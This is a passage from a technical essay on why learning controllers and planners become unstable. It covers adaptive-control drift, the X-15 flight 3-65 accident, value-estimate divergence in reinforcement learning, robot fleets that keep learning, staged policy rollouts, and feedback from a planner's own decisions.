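z(t+1) − (2 + 2ε) z(t) + z(t−1) = 0

If each delivery is b times the previous one, this becomes b² − (2 + 2ε)b + 1 = 0. The solution below 1 is

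b = 1 + ε − √(2ε + ε²)

The agent now orders b times today's extra jars, and the eigenvalue is αb instead of α. The system is stable as long as α is below 1/b. The drawback is a larger average squared difference between one day's delivery and the next. The last column of this table shows the increase, assuming that α is 1 and that deliveries also vary at random.

| Cost on the jars themselves, ε | Share of today's extra reordered, b | Largest tolerable over-delivery | Increase in unevenness |
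|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.956 | 4.6% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.868 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.642 | 56% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.268 | 273% | 58% |

Penalizing the size of each order has the same effect here, because each day's order is delivered the next day. Even a tiny penalty creates some margin, but the developers have to know they need one.

Better sensors don't necessarily help. In another of Hardt and Recht's examples, the controller measures an object's position, estimates its velocity and pushes it towards a target. The more accurate the sensor, the more the best estimator relies on its model of how disturbances move the object. With a perfect sensor, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is even slightly stronger than the model predicts. Hardt and Recht conclude that improving the predictions in a feedback system can make it more sensitive to errors elsewhere.

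### A proof, and the machine it didn't fit

Instead of estimating a model, an adaptive controller can adjust its own gains directly. Take a machine whose output y follows

dy/dt = −y + 2u

and suppose that the designers want it to follow a command r as smoothly as a reference model, dm/dt = −3m + 3r. The controller applies u = hr − ky, where k is the feedback gain and h the command gain. If the designers knew the machine exactly, they would set k to 1 and h to 1.5.

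An adaptive controller starts from other values and corrects them using the error e = y − m:

dk/dt = γey and dh/dt = −γer

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, engineers combine all the errors into a single positive number:

V = e²/2 + ((k − 1)² + (h − 1.5)²) / γ

Differentiating V gives dV/dt = −3e², so V never increases. The gains therefore stay bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded command. The proof sets no upper limit on the adaptation speed.

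Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated this type of controller on a slightly different machine, adding a fast, well-damped component between the controller and the machine. The component delays slow commands by about an eighth of a second, a lag small enough that most engineers would leave it out of the model.

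With the lag included, the equation for the system's natural motions at a fixed gain k is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

For positive k, the motions die out only if 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259, so k must be below about 17. The simple model has no such limit. At k = 17, the system oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half times a second.

A fixed gain of 1 would be far below the limit, but adaptation can push the gain past it. In one simulation, the command contained a wave at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the lag reverses the machine's response, so a push in one direction appears as movement in the other. The adaptation rule depends on the direction of the response, so the reversal made its corrections increase the error until the system became unstable.

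The gain can also rise when the command is constant and the measurement contains a small ripple n. Suppose the command is 2 and the output is on target apart from the ripple, so that y = 2 + n and e = n. The feedback gain then changes at the rate γ(2n + n²). The 2n term averages to zero, but n² is never negative and averages 0.125 for a ripple of ±0.5, so the gain keeps rising even though the machine is already doing what the designers want.

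How damaging this was to adaptive control is a matter of interpretation. In a 1983 reply to an earlier version of the paper, Karl Johan Åström attributed the failures to commands that contained too little information or contained it at frequencies where the model was wrong. That explains the instability, but a designer can't always choose the commands and disturbances a machine will meet.

### What the repairs give up

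Engineers responded by changing the adaptation rule. The figures below are for the machine above.

| Repair | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Adaptation stops while the error is small, for example below 0.6 for a ripple of ±0.5 | The designers must know the size of the ripple, and real errors below 0.6 remain |
| Projection | The controller keeps each gain within fixed limits, for example k below 10 | The designers must know a safe range in advance |
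| Leakage | The rule subtracts a small fraction of the gain, σk, at each moment | When there is nothing to learn, a correct gain leaks away too |
| Normalised updates | The rule divides each correction by a number that grows with the signals | This slows the drift but doesn't stop it |

With leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović analysed in the 1980s, the gain settles where the ripple raises it as fast as the leakage lowers it. If the ripple raises the gain by 0.06 a second and the leakage removes 2% of the gain a second, the gain settles at 3. Without the ripple, the leakage pulls the gain below 1, and the machine follows the reference model less closely. In 1987, Kumpati Narendra and Anuradha Annaswamy proposed making the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so that it shrinks as the error does.

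Designers often combine several of these rules. The combination can keep the system stable if the neglected part of the machine is small enough, but someone still has to estimate its size. Projection is the easiest of these rules to adopt in a learning planner. It limits the controller's settings, whereas a safety filter limits the controller's actions.

### How quiet operation leads to sudden oscillation

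A constant command contains too little information to settle both gains. For a constant command r, the output settles at

y = 2hr / (1 + 2k)

which equals r whenever h = k + 0.5. The gains (1, 1.5), (5, 5.5) and (16, 16.5) all hold the output on target, although the last pair is close to the stability limit. Changing the command from 2 to 3 and waiting doesn't help, because the same pairs remain correct.

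Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps providing information about every combination of the unknown numbers. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply these numbers, here (−y, r). The condition is that there are a window length T and a positive number μ such that, over every window of T steps,

smallest eigenvalue of Σ φφᵀ ≥ μ

With a constant command of 2, φ is always (−2, 2). The sum of φφᵀ over N steps is N × [4 −4; −4 4], which has eigenvalues 8N and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which k and h rise by equal amounts, so the data can't correct a drift in that direction. Varying the command in a slow wave would fix this, because the output would lag behind the command and the two signals would no longer be proportional.

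The drift can go unnoticed for a long time. If a ripple raises k by 0.1 a day from a starting value of 1, the machine performs well for about 160 days, then starts to shake when k passes 17. In some adaptive systems, the shaking gives the controller the information it lacked, so it corrects its gains, the shaking stops, and the drift begins again. Brian Anderson described these bursts in 1985 and traced them to the lack of persistent excitation. A shop owner who saw a burst would probably look for something that had changed that morning, although the cause had been building up for months.

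Developers can prevent the drift by deliberately varying the commands, though this reduces performance somewhat. The variation has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate, or it does the same damage as the fast wave in the Rohrs simulation. Developers can also pause adaptation while there is nothing to learn, or keep training on stored data from more varied periods.

### The loss of X-15 flight 3-65

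The best-known failure of an adaptive controller on real hardware happened on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew so high that its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

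Only one of the three X-15s had the adaptive system, the Honeywell MH-96. Instead of estimating a model of the aircraft, the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. The oscillation provided the excitation needed for adaptation, but the design deliberately kept the aircraft near the edge of stability.

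NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system kept the aircraft's response to its controls nearly the same over a very wide range of air pressures, and that the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. It also describes two weaknesses: the pilot's commands could lower the gain at a bad moment, and the gain sometimes rose above the critical value, which made the aircraft's movements grow.

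At high altitude, the gain rose to its maximum because the tail surfaces had little effect. Suppose a surface has a tenth of its usual effect and the gain is ten times higher to compensate. If the aircraft then dives into thick air and the gain doesn't fall in time, each correction is ten times too strong.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence of events:

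| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | An electric motor in an experiment on the wingtip starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, exceeds the intended angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
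| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft at high altitude |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system starts to oscillate, moving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The oscillation began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft by moving the control surfaces so rapidly that it overloaded the structure. They add that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the adaptive system when he took direct control, as he was supposed to.

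They also blame other factors. Managers hadn't required tests of the experimental equipment, which had never run on a high-altitude flight. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers had clear signs of trouble but kept telling him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the controllers could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission.

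In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) studied the crash as a control problem by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and dived in a spin while the adaptive gain oscillated. Unlike the real aircraft, it didn't rock its wings excessively and never recovered from the spin.

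Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It keeps a fixed baseline controller, adjusts several numbers instead of one gain per axis, and subtracts the part of the error caused by an actuator reaching its limit. Without that subtraction, a controller could keep raising its gains to correct an error that no command can remove. The new design recovered from the same simulated fault. They claim that with modern adaptive control, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe.

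That claim goes well beyond their evidence. They assumed the 80% loss to represent an electrical disturbance whose effects weren't known in detail, and their simulation didn't include a pilot reading a misleading instrument. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and put more weight on the interactions between electrical power, instruments and flight control. A better adaptive system might have prevented the final oscillation, but it could hardly have corrected the display or led ground control to abort.

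Sources also disagree about whether vertigo affected Adams's flying. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original investigation counted it as a contributing factor, partly because it would explain why he didn't notice the drift in heading. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation, having found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They suggest that concentrating on the wing-rocking may have distracted him.

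### What carries over to neural networks

Annaswamy compared the two fields in *Adaptive Control and Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Adaptive control learns in real time and offers strict guarantees, but only for machines whose equations have a known structure. Reinforcement learning handles a much wider range of machines and tasks and can find nearly optimal policies, usually after long training in simulation or on large datasets, but its guarantees are much weaker.

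The ordering example also applies to a trained neural network, because it concerns the best policy for a given goal, whatever method finds it. If training succeeded, a network trained in a simulator where α is exactly 1 would learn to repeat each day's extra order. Varying α during training would favor smaller orders. The developers can also test the finished policy by making the simulated supplier deliver 5% or 20% too much and checking whether the orders grow.

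The gain limit of 17 also carries over, because a machine with the neglected lag becomes unstable at that gain whether an engineer, an adaptation rule or a neural network set it. The upward drift may not carry over, because in the example it comes from multiplying the error by the measured output, and a network trained on rewards uses a different update. The network may still drift, since ordinary operation leaves many combinations of a large network's parameters undetermined, but the Rohrs simulations can't show how fast or in which direction.

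The stability proof is the hardest part to transfer. It worked because the unknown gains entered the equations linearly, so the adaptation could cancel every term that might have increased V. A deep network's parameters affect its output in more complicated ways, and a planner's reward may not reveal the direction of the error. Persistent excitation is also much harder to achieve, because a single slow wave can determine two gains, but no shop could vary its routine enough to determine every parameter of a large network.

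One way to avoid this is to keep the part that adapts during operation small. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021), by Annaswamy and colleagues, combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with an adaptive inner controller. The policy supplies the desired motion, and the inner controller steers the real machine towards that motion when the machine differs from the simulator. They tested the combination on a simulated drone landing on a moving platform. The stability guarantee depends on assumptions about the form of the machine's equations, so a lag left out of those equations could still undermine it.

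More recent work also puts stability ahead of performance. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) follows the order in its title for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) proposes "stabilization learning", in which a policy must first bring the system back to a desired set of states before improving its performance. It restates 11 types of problem in this form, including a robot pushing a T-shaped block into place. This shows how widely the idea could apply, but not that the resulting controllers tolerate model errors better.

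With this approach, the ordering agent's developers would specify a normal delivery size before rewarding steadiness. They would still have to choose the right size, because an agent that reliably returns to 100 jars a day is stable even if the shop sells only 60.

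## How value estimates fail when a robot fleet keeps learning

Unlike an adaptive controller, a planner that learns from rewards often can't measure its error at every moment, because the result of a choice may arrive minutes or days later. It therefore learns to predict the result and usually corrects each prediction using another prediction. Errors can then reinforce themselves, even if the reward is right and every update is small.

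### Learning a prediction from another prediction

Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to learn a value estimate. After each step, the program compares its estimate for the state it left with the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the state it reached:

V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where α is the step size. Suppose the shop planner expects 6 points by closing time. It then earns 1 point and expects 7 more from the new state. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, and with α at 0.1, the old estimate rises from 6 to 6.13. The program has learned something without waiting for closing time. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

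A two-state example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook shows how value estimates can fail. Suppose the program estimates the value of a state as w times the number of jars on the robot's tray. The tray holds one jar in the first state and two in the second, so the estimates are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and then the shift ends. Neither step earns a reward, so both true values are zero.

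If the program updates only the first state, each update gives

w ← w + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

The weight grows by 8% with each update. If it starts at 1, it passes 10 after 30 updates and 100 after 60. The two estimates share w, so raising the first also raises the second, and the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the correction still has the wrong sign. With a step size of 0.01, the weight grows by 0.8% per update.

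Updating the second state would solve the problem. Its target is zero, so each update gives w ← w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w, and one such update for every six of the first state is enough to make w shrink. But a program that learns from an old log may have no usable records from the second state, for example because the old policy always took an action there that the current policy never takes.

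This kind of divergence requires three conditions, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them prevents the runaway growth in the example but has drawbacks.

| Ingredient | What happens in the example without it | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Function approximation: states share parameters | Each state has its own number, so the first estimate settles at 0.9 times the second | The program can't apply what it learned to a new camera image |
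| Bootstrapping: the target contains a prediction | The target is the actual return, 0, so w shrinks by 10% per update | The program has to wait for the end of each attempt, and its targets vary more |
| Off-policy data: the records come from a different policy | The program updates both states equally often, so w shrinks by 35% per pair | The developers have to discard old records after each policy change |

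A robot fleet has good reasons to combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, since its robots work from images, their tasks take minutes, and every recorded attempt uses robot time. Learning with all three doesn't always diverge, but it is no longer guaranteed to converge.

### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

Value estimates can also be too high without growing forever. Suppose the planner can choose among ten subgoals, each truly worth 5 points, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The highest estimate is almost certain to be 6, even though the subgoal it belongs to is worth no more than the others.

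Bootstrapping passes this error on. If every target includes the highest estimate for the next state, with a new error of 1 point each time, the total overestimate approaches 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 points. A planner can correct its estimate if it tries the overrated subgoal and gets a worse result than predicted, but one that trains only on an old log can't try it, so the error may remain.

A common remedy is to train two value networks and use the lower estimate. If their errors are independent, both are too high only a quarter of the time. With two subgoals, the average error in the chosen subgoal's estimate falls from +0.5 to −0.125. With ten, it falls only from +1 to +0.89, because at least one subgoal will probably have two estimates that are too high. The remedy helps even less when a planner writes its own subgoals, because it then has far more than ten options.

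### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which learning a new task worsens performance on old ones.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two new kinds of object in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. According to an earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. The tasks weren't getting harder, so the network had become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues found the same decline in reinforcement-learning problems and with many variations of the network and training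 method.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a small fraction of its least-used units to random values. Reinforcement learning may need something like this even in a shop that never changes, because each new policy produces different data.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that plasticity loss was common when the environment changed for programs that learn only from their current policy's data. Several remedies from other settings failed, sometimes doing worse than no remedy. Methods that continually renew the network, for example by pulling its parameters back towards their starting values, worked more consistently. Researchers haven't agreed on a cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that variously link the loss to dormant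 neurons, the curvature of the error and a "spectral collapse" in the network.

### Sixteen robots that share one policy

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports the fullest test of value learning on a working fleet. The team trained a single policy for 16 real two-armed robots. Four robots restocked groceries, which included correcting misplaced items and opening freezer doors. The other twelve worked in groups of three on longer tasks, which took 3 to 5 minutes. One group made tea, one made fruit juice, one made cocktails and one packed shoes.

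The policy receives a short command such as "Make Tea", and the reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. It generates the movements directly, one second at a time, without a separate planner. The results therefore apply to a policy that keeps learning to carry out commands, and don't establish whether a planner issuing those commands could keep learning too.

The policy and value networks first learned from 652.5 hours of recorded data. About half of it was successful human demonstrations, and the rest came from earlier policies and from people deliberately exploring ways to fail. The fleet then worked for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours of new data. A central computer trained on old and new data in roughly equal parts and sent the updated policy to all robots every 50 training steps.

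This system has all three elements of the deadly triad, so the team added several safeguards to its value learning. The system trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. Its targets come from a copy of the value network that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. In the two-jar example, such a copy would cut the growth from 8% per update to about 0.4%, but wouldn't stop it.

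A fixed range for the targets prevents runaway growth. A second network predicts how the value estimates are distributed across the actions recorded in similar situations, using 201 levels from −0.1 to 1.1, so no target can exceed 1.1, however large the raw estimates become. In the two-jar example, the first estimate would stop growing at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, although the true value is zero.

The system also avoids searching for the highest value among all possible actions. Its target is a quantile of the predicted spread, which is the level that a chosen share of the recorded actions doesn't exceed. During deployment, that share is

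0.9 − 0.3 × uncertainty

where uncertainty runs from 0 (all the probability on one level) to 1 (evenly spread over all levels). If the log contains ten actions for a situation, the target is the ninth-lowest value at an uncertainty of 0 and the eighth-lowest at 0.5. The estimates are therefore more cautious when the values are spread out. But a wide spread can also mean that some recorded actions really are better than others, and then the extra caution is unnecessary.

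To update the policy, Wang and colleagues use the same kind of formula that predicted the wrong-drawer failures under a learned judge:

new frequency is proportional to reference frequency × exp(value / 2)

The reference policy imitates the human demonstrations and never changes. If it chooses equally often between a movement with a value of 1 and one with a value of 0, the new policy would choose them 62% and 38% of the time. Even a badly wrong estimate can therefore shift a single choice only moderately. But a five-minute task contains about 300 such choices, so small shifts can add up. During deployment, the team also froze the part of the policy that interprets images and language, and updated only the part that produces movements.

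### What the fleet gained, and how people helped

The table gives average scores on the real robots. Each grocery attempt counts as either a success or a failure. On the longer tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1 point for success, half a point for a minor fault or a single retry, and 0 for failure.

| Training method | Grocery tasks (real robots) | Longer tasks (real robots) |
|---|---|---|
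| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger: imitation with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP: learning from the robots' own attempts in rounds | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, recorded data only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average score across all eight tasks rose from 0.76 with imitation to 0.95. Scores include partial credit, so 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% success rate. A robot that makes a minor fault in one of six steps on every attempt would still score 0.92. Most of the gain from deployment came on the longer tasks, because the grocery scores were already close to the maximum.

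The way the system represented value clearly affected its scores. With an older method that learns a single number for each situation, deployment raised the score on the longer tasks only from 0.72 to 0.78. Adjusting the quantile to the uncertainty, instead of fixing it at its average, raised the overall score before deployment from 0.84 to 0.88, although the fixed quantile did better on three of the eight tasks. The team didn't test the system without the lower-of-two rule, the slow copy or the fixed reference policy, so the results don't show which of these safeguards it needed.

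In a successful tea-making attempt, the estimated value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. Some of that rise comes from discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and 30 movements a second, a certain success five minutes away has a value of only 0.9999⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41. In a failed attempt, the estimate levelled off at about 0.6, which suggests that it also reflected progress, but the paper shows only these two attempts.

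Throughout deployment, an operator could take over whenever a robot needed correcting, and the system stored the operator's movements with the same success label as the rest of the attempt. This can distort the value estimate, because a robot's poor movement may get credit for a success that depended on the operator's correction. The system therefore went back to updating the estimate from one second to the next during deployment, instead of over the ten-second stretches it had used for the longer tasks in the first stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer stretches worked less well because they mixed the robot's choices with the operator's.

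The paper doesn't report what share of the data came from operators or compare runs with and without operators. HG-DAgger also used human corrections and about 60 robot-hours of new data but scored much lower on the longer tasks, so corrections alone probably don't explain the gain. Four hours of deployment is too short to show whether the value networks would lose plasticity over months of work.

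### From four robots to ninety-six

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, avoids value estimates by training robots to imitate the fleet's own successful attempts. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of its camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended, finds the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts, and trains on those more often.

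A method without value estimates avoids their divergence and overestimation, but its policy can only learn from actions that some robot has already performed successfully. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of what to practise. When 16 robots packed phones into boxes, they succeeded 86.7% of the time with this selection and 64.2% when the program sampled all successes equally. The starting policy had succeeded 79.2% of the time, so imitating its own successes without this selection made it worse.

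The team trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. Within each task, the starting policy and the working time per robot stayed the same as the fleet grew. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but gave no new demonstrations or corrections. The team then tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task (real robots) | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
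|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

In all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended with a lower success rate than it started with, although the drops for flowers and clothes are small enough to be due to chance. For packing phones, the success rate rose with every increase in fleet size, to 70.8% with 8 robots, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. The team suggests that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to match their failures.

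Because each robot worked for the same time, 96 robots collected about 24 times as much experience as four. The maximum size of the store of recent successes also grew with the fleet, from about 3 hours of movement for four robots to about 78 hours for 96. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. Running 16 robots for six times as long would help separate the two. Either way, the small-fleet results are relevant to a shop with two robots, because it would need a long time to collect as much data as a large fleet.

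The success rate also varied with how often the robots received a new policy. With 16 robots packing phones, it was 75.0% with updates every 100 training steps, 86.7% with updates every 500 and 80.0% with updates every 1,500. The team suggests that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy. The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance, because it amounts to eight attempts in 120.

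During the 96-robot run, the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, and people had to label every one. Using a learned judge instead would save a lot of work but bring back the judge's errors.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A fleet that receives new tasks also has to keep its old skills. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) compares two ways of teaching a robot policy one task after another. The usual way trains the policy to copy demonstrations directly. The alternative has the policy propose eight short movement sequences for the same image, scores each one by how closely it matches the demonstration, and makes the proposals that score above the group's average more likely. This method needs no learned value estimate and no robot time during training.

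In simulation, the policy learned six tasks together and then four more one at a time, with ten demonstrations for each new task. It also continued to train on five saved demonstrations of each old task. The team measured forgetting as the average drop in success on a task after the policy had learned later ones.

| Group of tasks | Forgetting with direct copying | Forgetting with scored proposals |
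|---|---|---|
| Different objects (simulation) | 6.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Different positions (simulation) | 14.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Different goals (simulation) | 25.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Long tasks (simulation) | 17.3 points | 12.8 points |
| Four tasks in sequence (real robot) | 18.3 points | 6.1 points |

The new method also learned new tasks better. On the real robot, its success rate just after learning each task averaged 80.0%, compared with 56.3% for direct copying. But the reward measures similarity to a demonstration, so someone has to demonstrate every new task, and a robot that finds a different way to do a task gets little reward. And learning a handful of tasks in sequence tests forgetting, not the slow loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found over thousands of tasks.

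### Testing an update before every robot runs it

Any of these methods can produce a worse policy, as the small fleets did. Software companies limit this risk with staged releases, in which a few machines receive an update first. A robot fleet could do the same:

1. Save the current policy, value estimates and training state.
2. Install the new policy on a few robots while the others keep the old one.
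3. Give both groups the same mix of tasks, and swap the policies between robots partway through.
4. Compare successes, breakages and time per task.
5. Install the new policy everywhere, or return to the old one.

The swap in step 3 matters because robots of the same model can perform very differently. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most. An update tested only on robots 3 and 4 would probably have looked good even if it was bad.

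The number of attempts required depends on how small a drop the developers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from success rate p₁ to p₂, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each version needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. A fall from 90% to 70% takes 59 attempts per version, or about an hour and a half for one restocking robot at 40 attempts an hour. A fall from 90% to 85% takes 682 attempts, or 17 hours. A fall of one percentage point would take more than 14,000 attempts, so a nightly test would almost certainly miss it. Ten such updates in a row could cost ten points without any of them failing the test. The developers should therefore also compare each update with a fixed older version, as well as with the one it replaces.

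Larger fleets can test faster. At 24 attempts a minute, the 96 robots could have completed the 118 attempts for the easier comparison in about five minutes. The 16-robot fleet completed 1,604 attempts in an eight-hour run, so it would have needed about 35 minutes for the same 118.

If developers restore an old policy after the value network has trained on the faulty policy's data, the network's estimates may push the restored policy in the same bad direction, so they need to restore the value network too. They also need to know which policy version produced each record so they can decide whether to keep it. Records of failed attempts may still be useful for training, but records with wrong success labels aren't.

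The papers used only some of these steps:

| System | Limited trial of each update | Comparison with other policies | Return to an earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning While Deploying | None described. Every robot receives each update | The finished policy, against the starting policy and other methods | None described |
| Learning from Fleet Experience | None described | Finished policies, on two robots kept out of training | Saved copies restart training after a crash, but the paper describes no return from a worse policy |
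| Towards Long-Lived Robots | Not needed during training, which uses recorded demonstrations | Tests on all the tasks learned so far, after each new one | None described |
| ROBO-COP | Tests each new policy in service | Checks before adoption | Keeps the old policy if the new one fails |

ROBO-COP is the only one that made each update pass a test before adopting it. Its checks would be harder to apply in the 16-robot system, which sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. The developers could keep training at that speed on the central computer and send the robots only the versions that pass.

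## How a planner's decisions change the data it learns from

A fair test of two policies gives both the same jobs. In ordinary operation, however, a planner receives results only for the jobs it assigns, with no data on how a different robot would have done them.

### A robot that never gets a third job

Suppose two restocking robots each succeed at 80% of their jobs. The planner gives each robot two jobs and from then on always picks the one with the better record. The first robot succeeds twice. The second fails twice, which happens to one in 25 robots with this success rate. The first robot's record can never fall to 0% because it has already succeeded twice, so the planner never picks the second robot again. After ten thousand more jobs, the planner would have a very accurate estimate for the first robot, but its estimate for the second would still be 0%.

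The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if a poor robot succeeds twice by luck, the planner keeps using it and soon records its failures. In a fleet of 96 equally good robots, this rule would give about four of them a success rate of 0% after their first two jobs.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving some jobs to robots that don't look best. The planner could, for example, send one job in ten to the robot with the worse record. In a simulator this uses only computing time. In the shop, if the idle robot really succeeds only 50% of the time, each of these jobs adds 0.3 failures on average. The planner would need about 36 jobs per robot to tell 50% from 80% reliably. At four exploratory jobs an hour, that takes nine hours and causes about 11 extra failures. The owner could limit the damage by testing the robot on plastic bottles, but that would reveal little about how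 it handles glass.

Many methods explore less as evidence builds up. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) analyses a search rule that gives uncertain options a bonus. The bonus's weight shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it falls to a tenth after 100 times as many trials. This makes sense if the options never change, but a planner that had learned to avoid a robot would rarely try it again after a software update a year later. Developers should therefore increase exploration after each update.

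### Correcting the log for who got which job

A planner that gives every robot some work can still misjudge them, because it doesn't divide easy and hard jobs evenly. Suppose two identical robots each succeed at 90% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones. The planner gives robot A 90 of 100 easy jobs and 10 of 100 hard ones, and gives robot B the rest.

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Raw success rate | Corrected success rate |
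|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 81 of 90 succeed | 5 of 10 succeed | 86% | 70% |
| Robot B | 9 of 10 succeed | 45 of 90 succeed | 54% | 70% |

The correction, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each success by the probability that the planner would give that job to that robot. For robot A, this gives 81 / 0.9 = 90 easy successes and 5 / 0.1 = 50 hard ones, or 140 out of 200.

Weighting works only if the planner assigns jobs partly at random and records the probability of each assignment. Developers can't reliably reconstruct these probabilities once the planner has changed. If robot A never gets a hard job, weighting can't show how it would perform on one. Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. Each of robot A's hard jobs counts as ten, so one more failure would lower its corrected success rate by five percentage points.

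The correction also assumes that assigning a job doesn't change later jobs. In a shop it often does, because robots wear out, improve with practice and leave the shelves in a different state.

### Retraining on results that the last version produced

Suppose the planner predicts how many jars in an aisle will need straightening each day, and sends a robot on one trip per jar. Customers push 10 jars out of place a day, and the robot itself knocks over half a jar per trip on average. The developers retrain the planner on each day's count, so the next prediction is

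θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

where θ is the number of trips, μ = 10 is the part that doesn't depend on the planner, and ε = 0.5 is the strength of the feedback. The table compares this robot with a clumsier one that displaces 1.2 jars per trip.

| Round of retraining | Trips when ε = 0.5 | Trips when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
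| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

The resting point is μ / (1 − ε), and each round multiplies the distance from it by ε. The planner settles at 20 trips with the first robot, but with the second, the number of trips increases until the robot has no time for anything else. Unlike the swings in the delayed queue, this growth does not depend on a delay and never changes direction.

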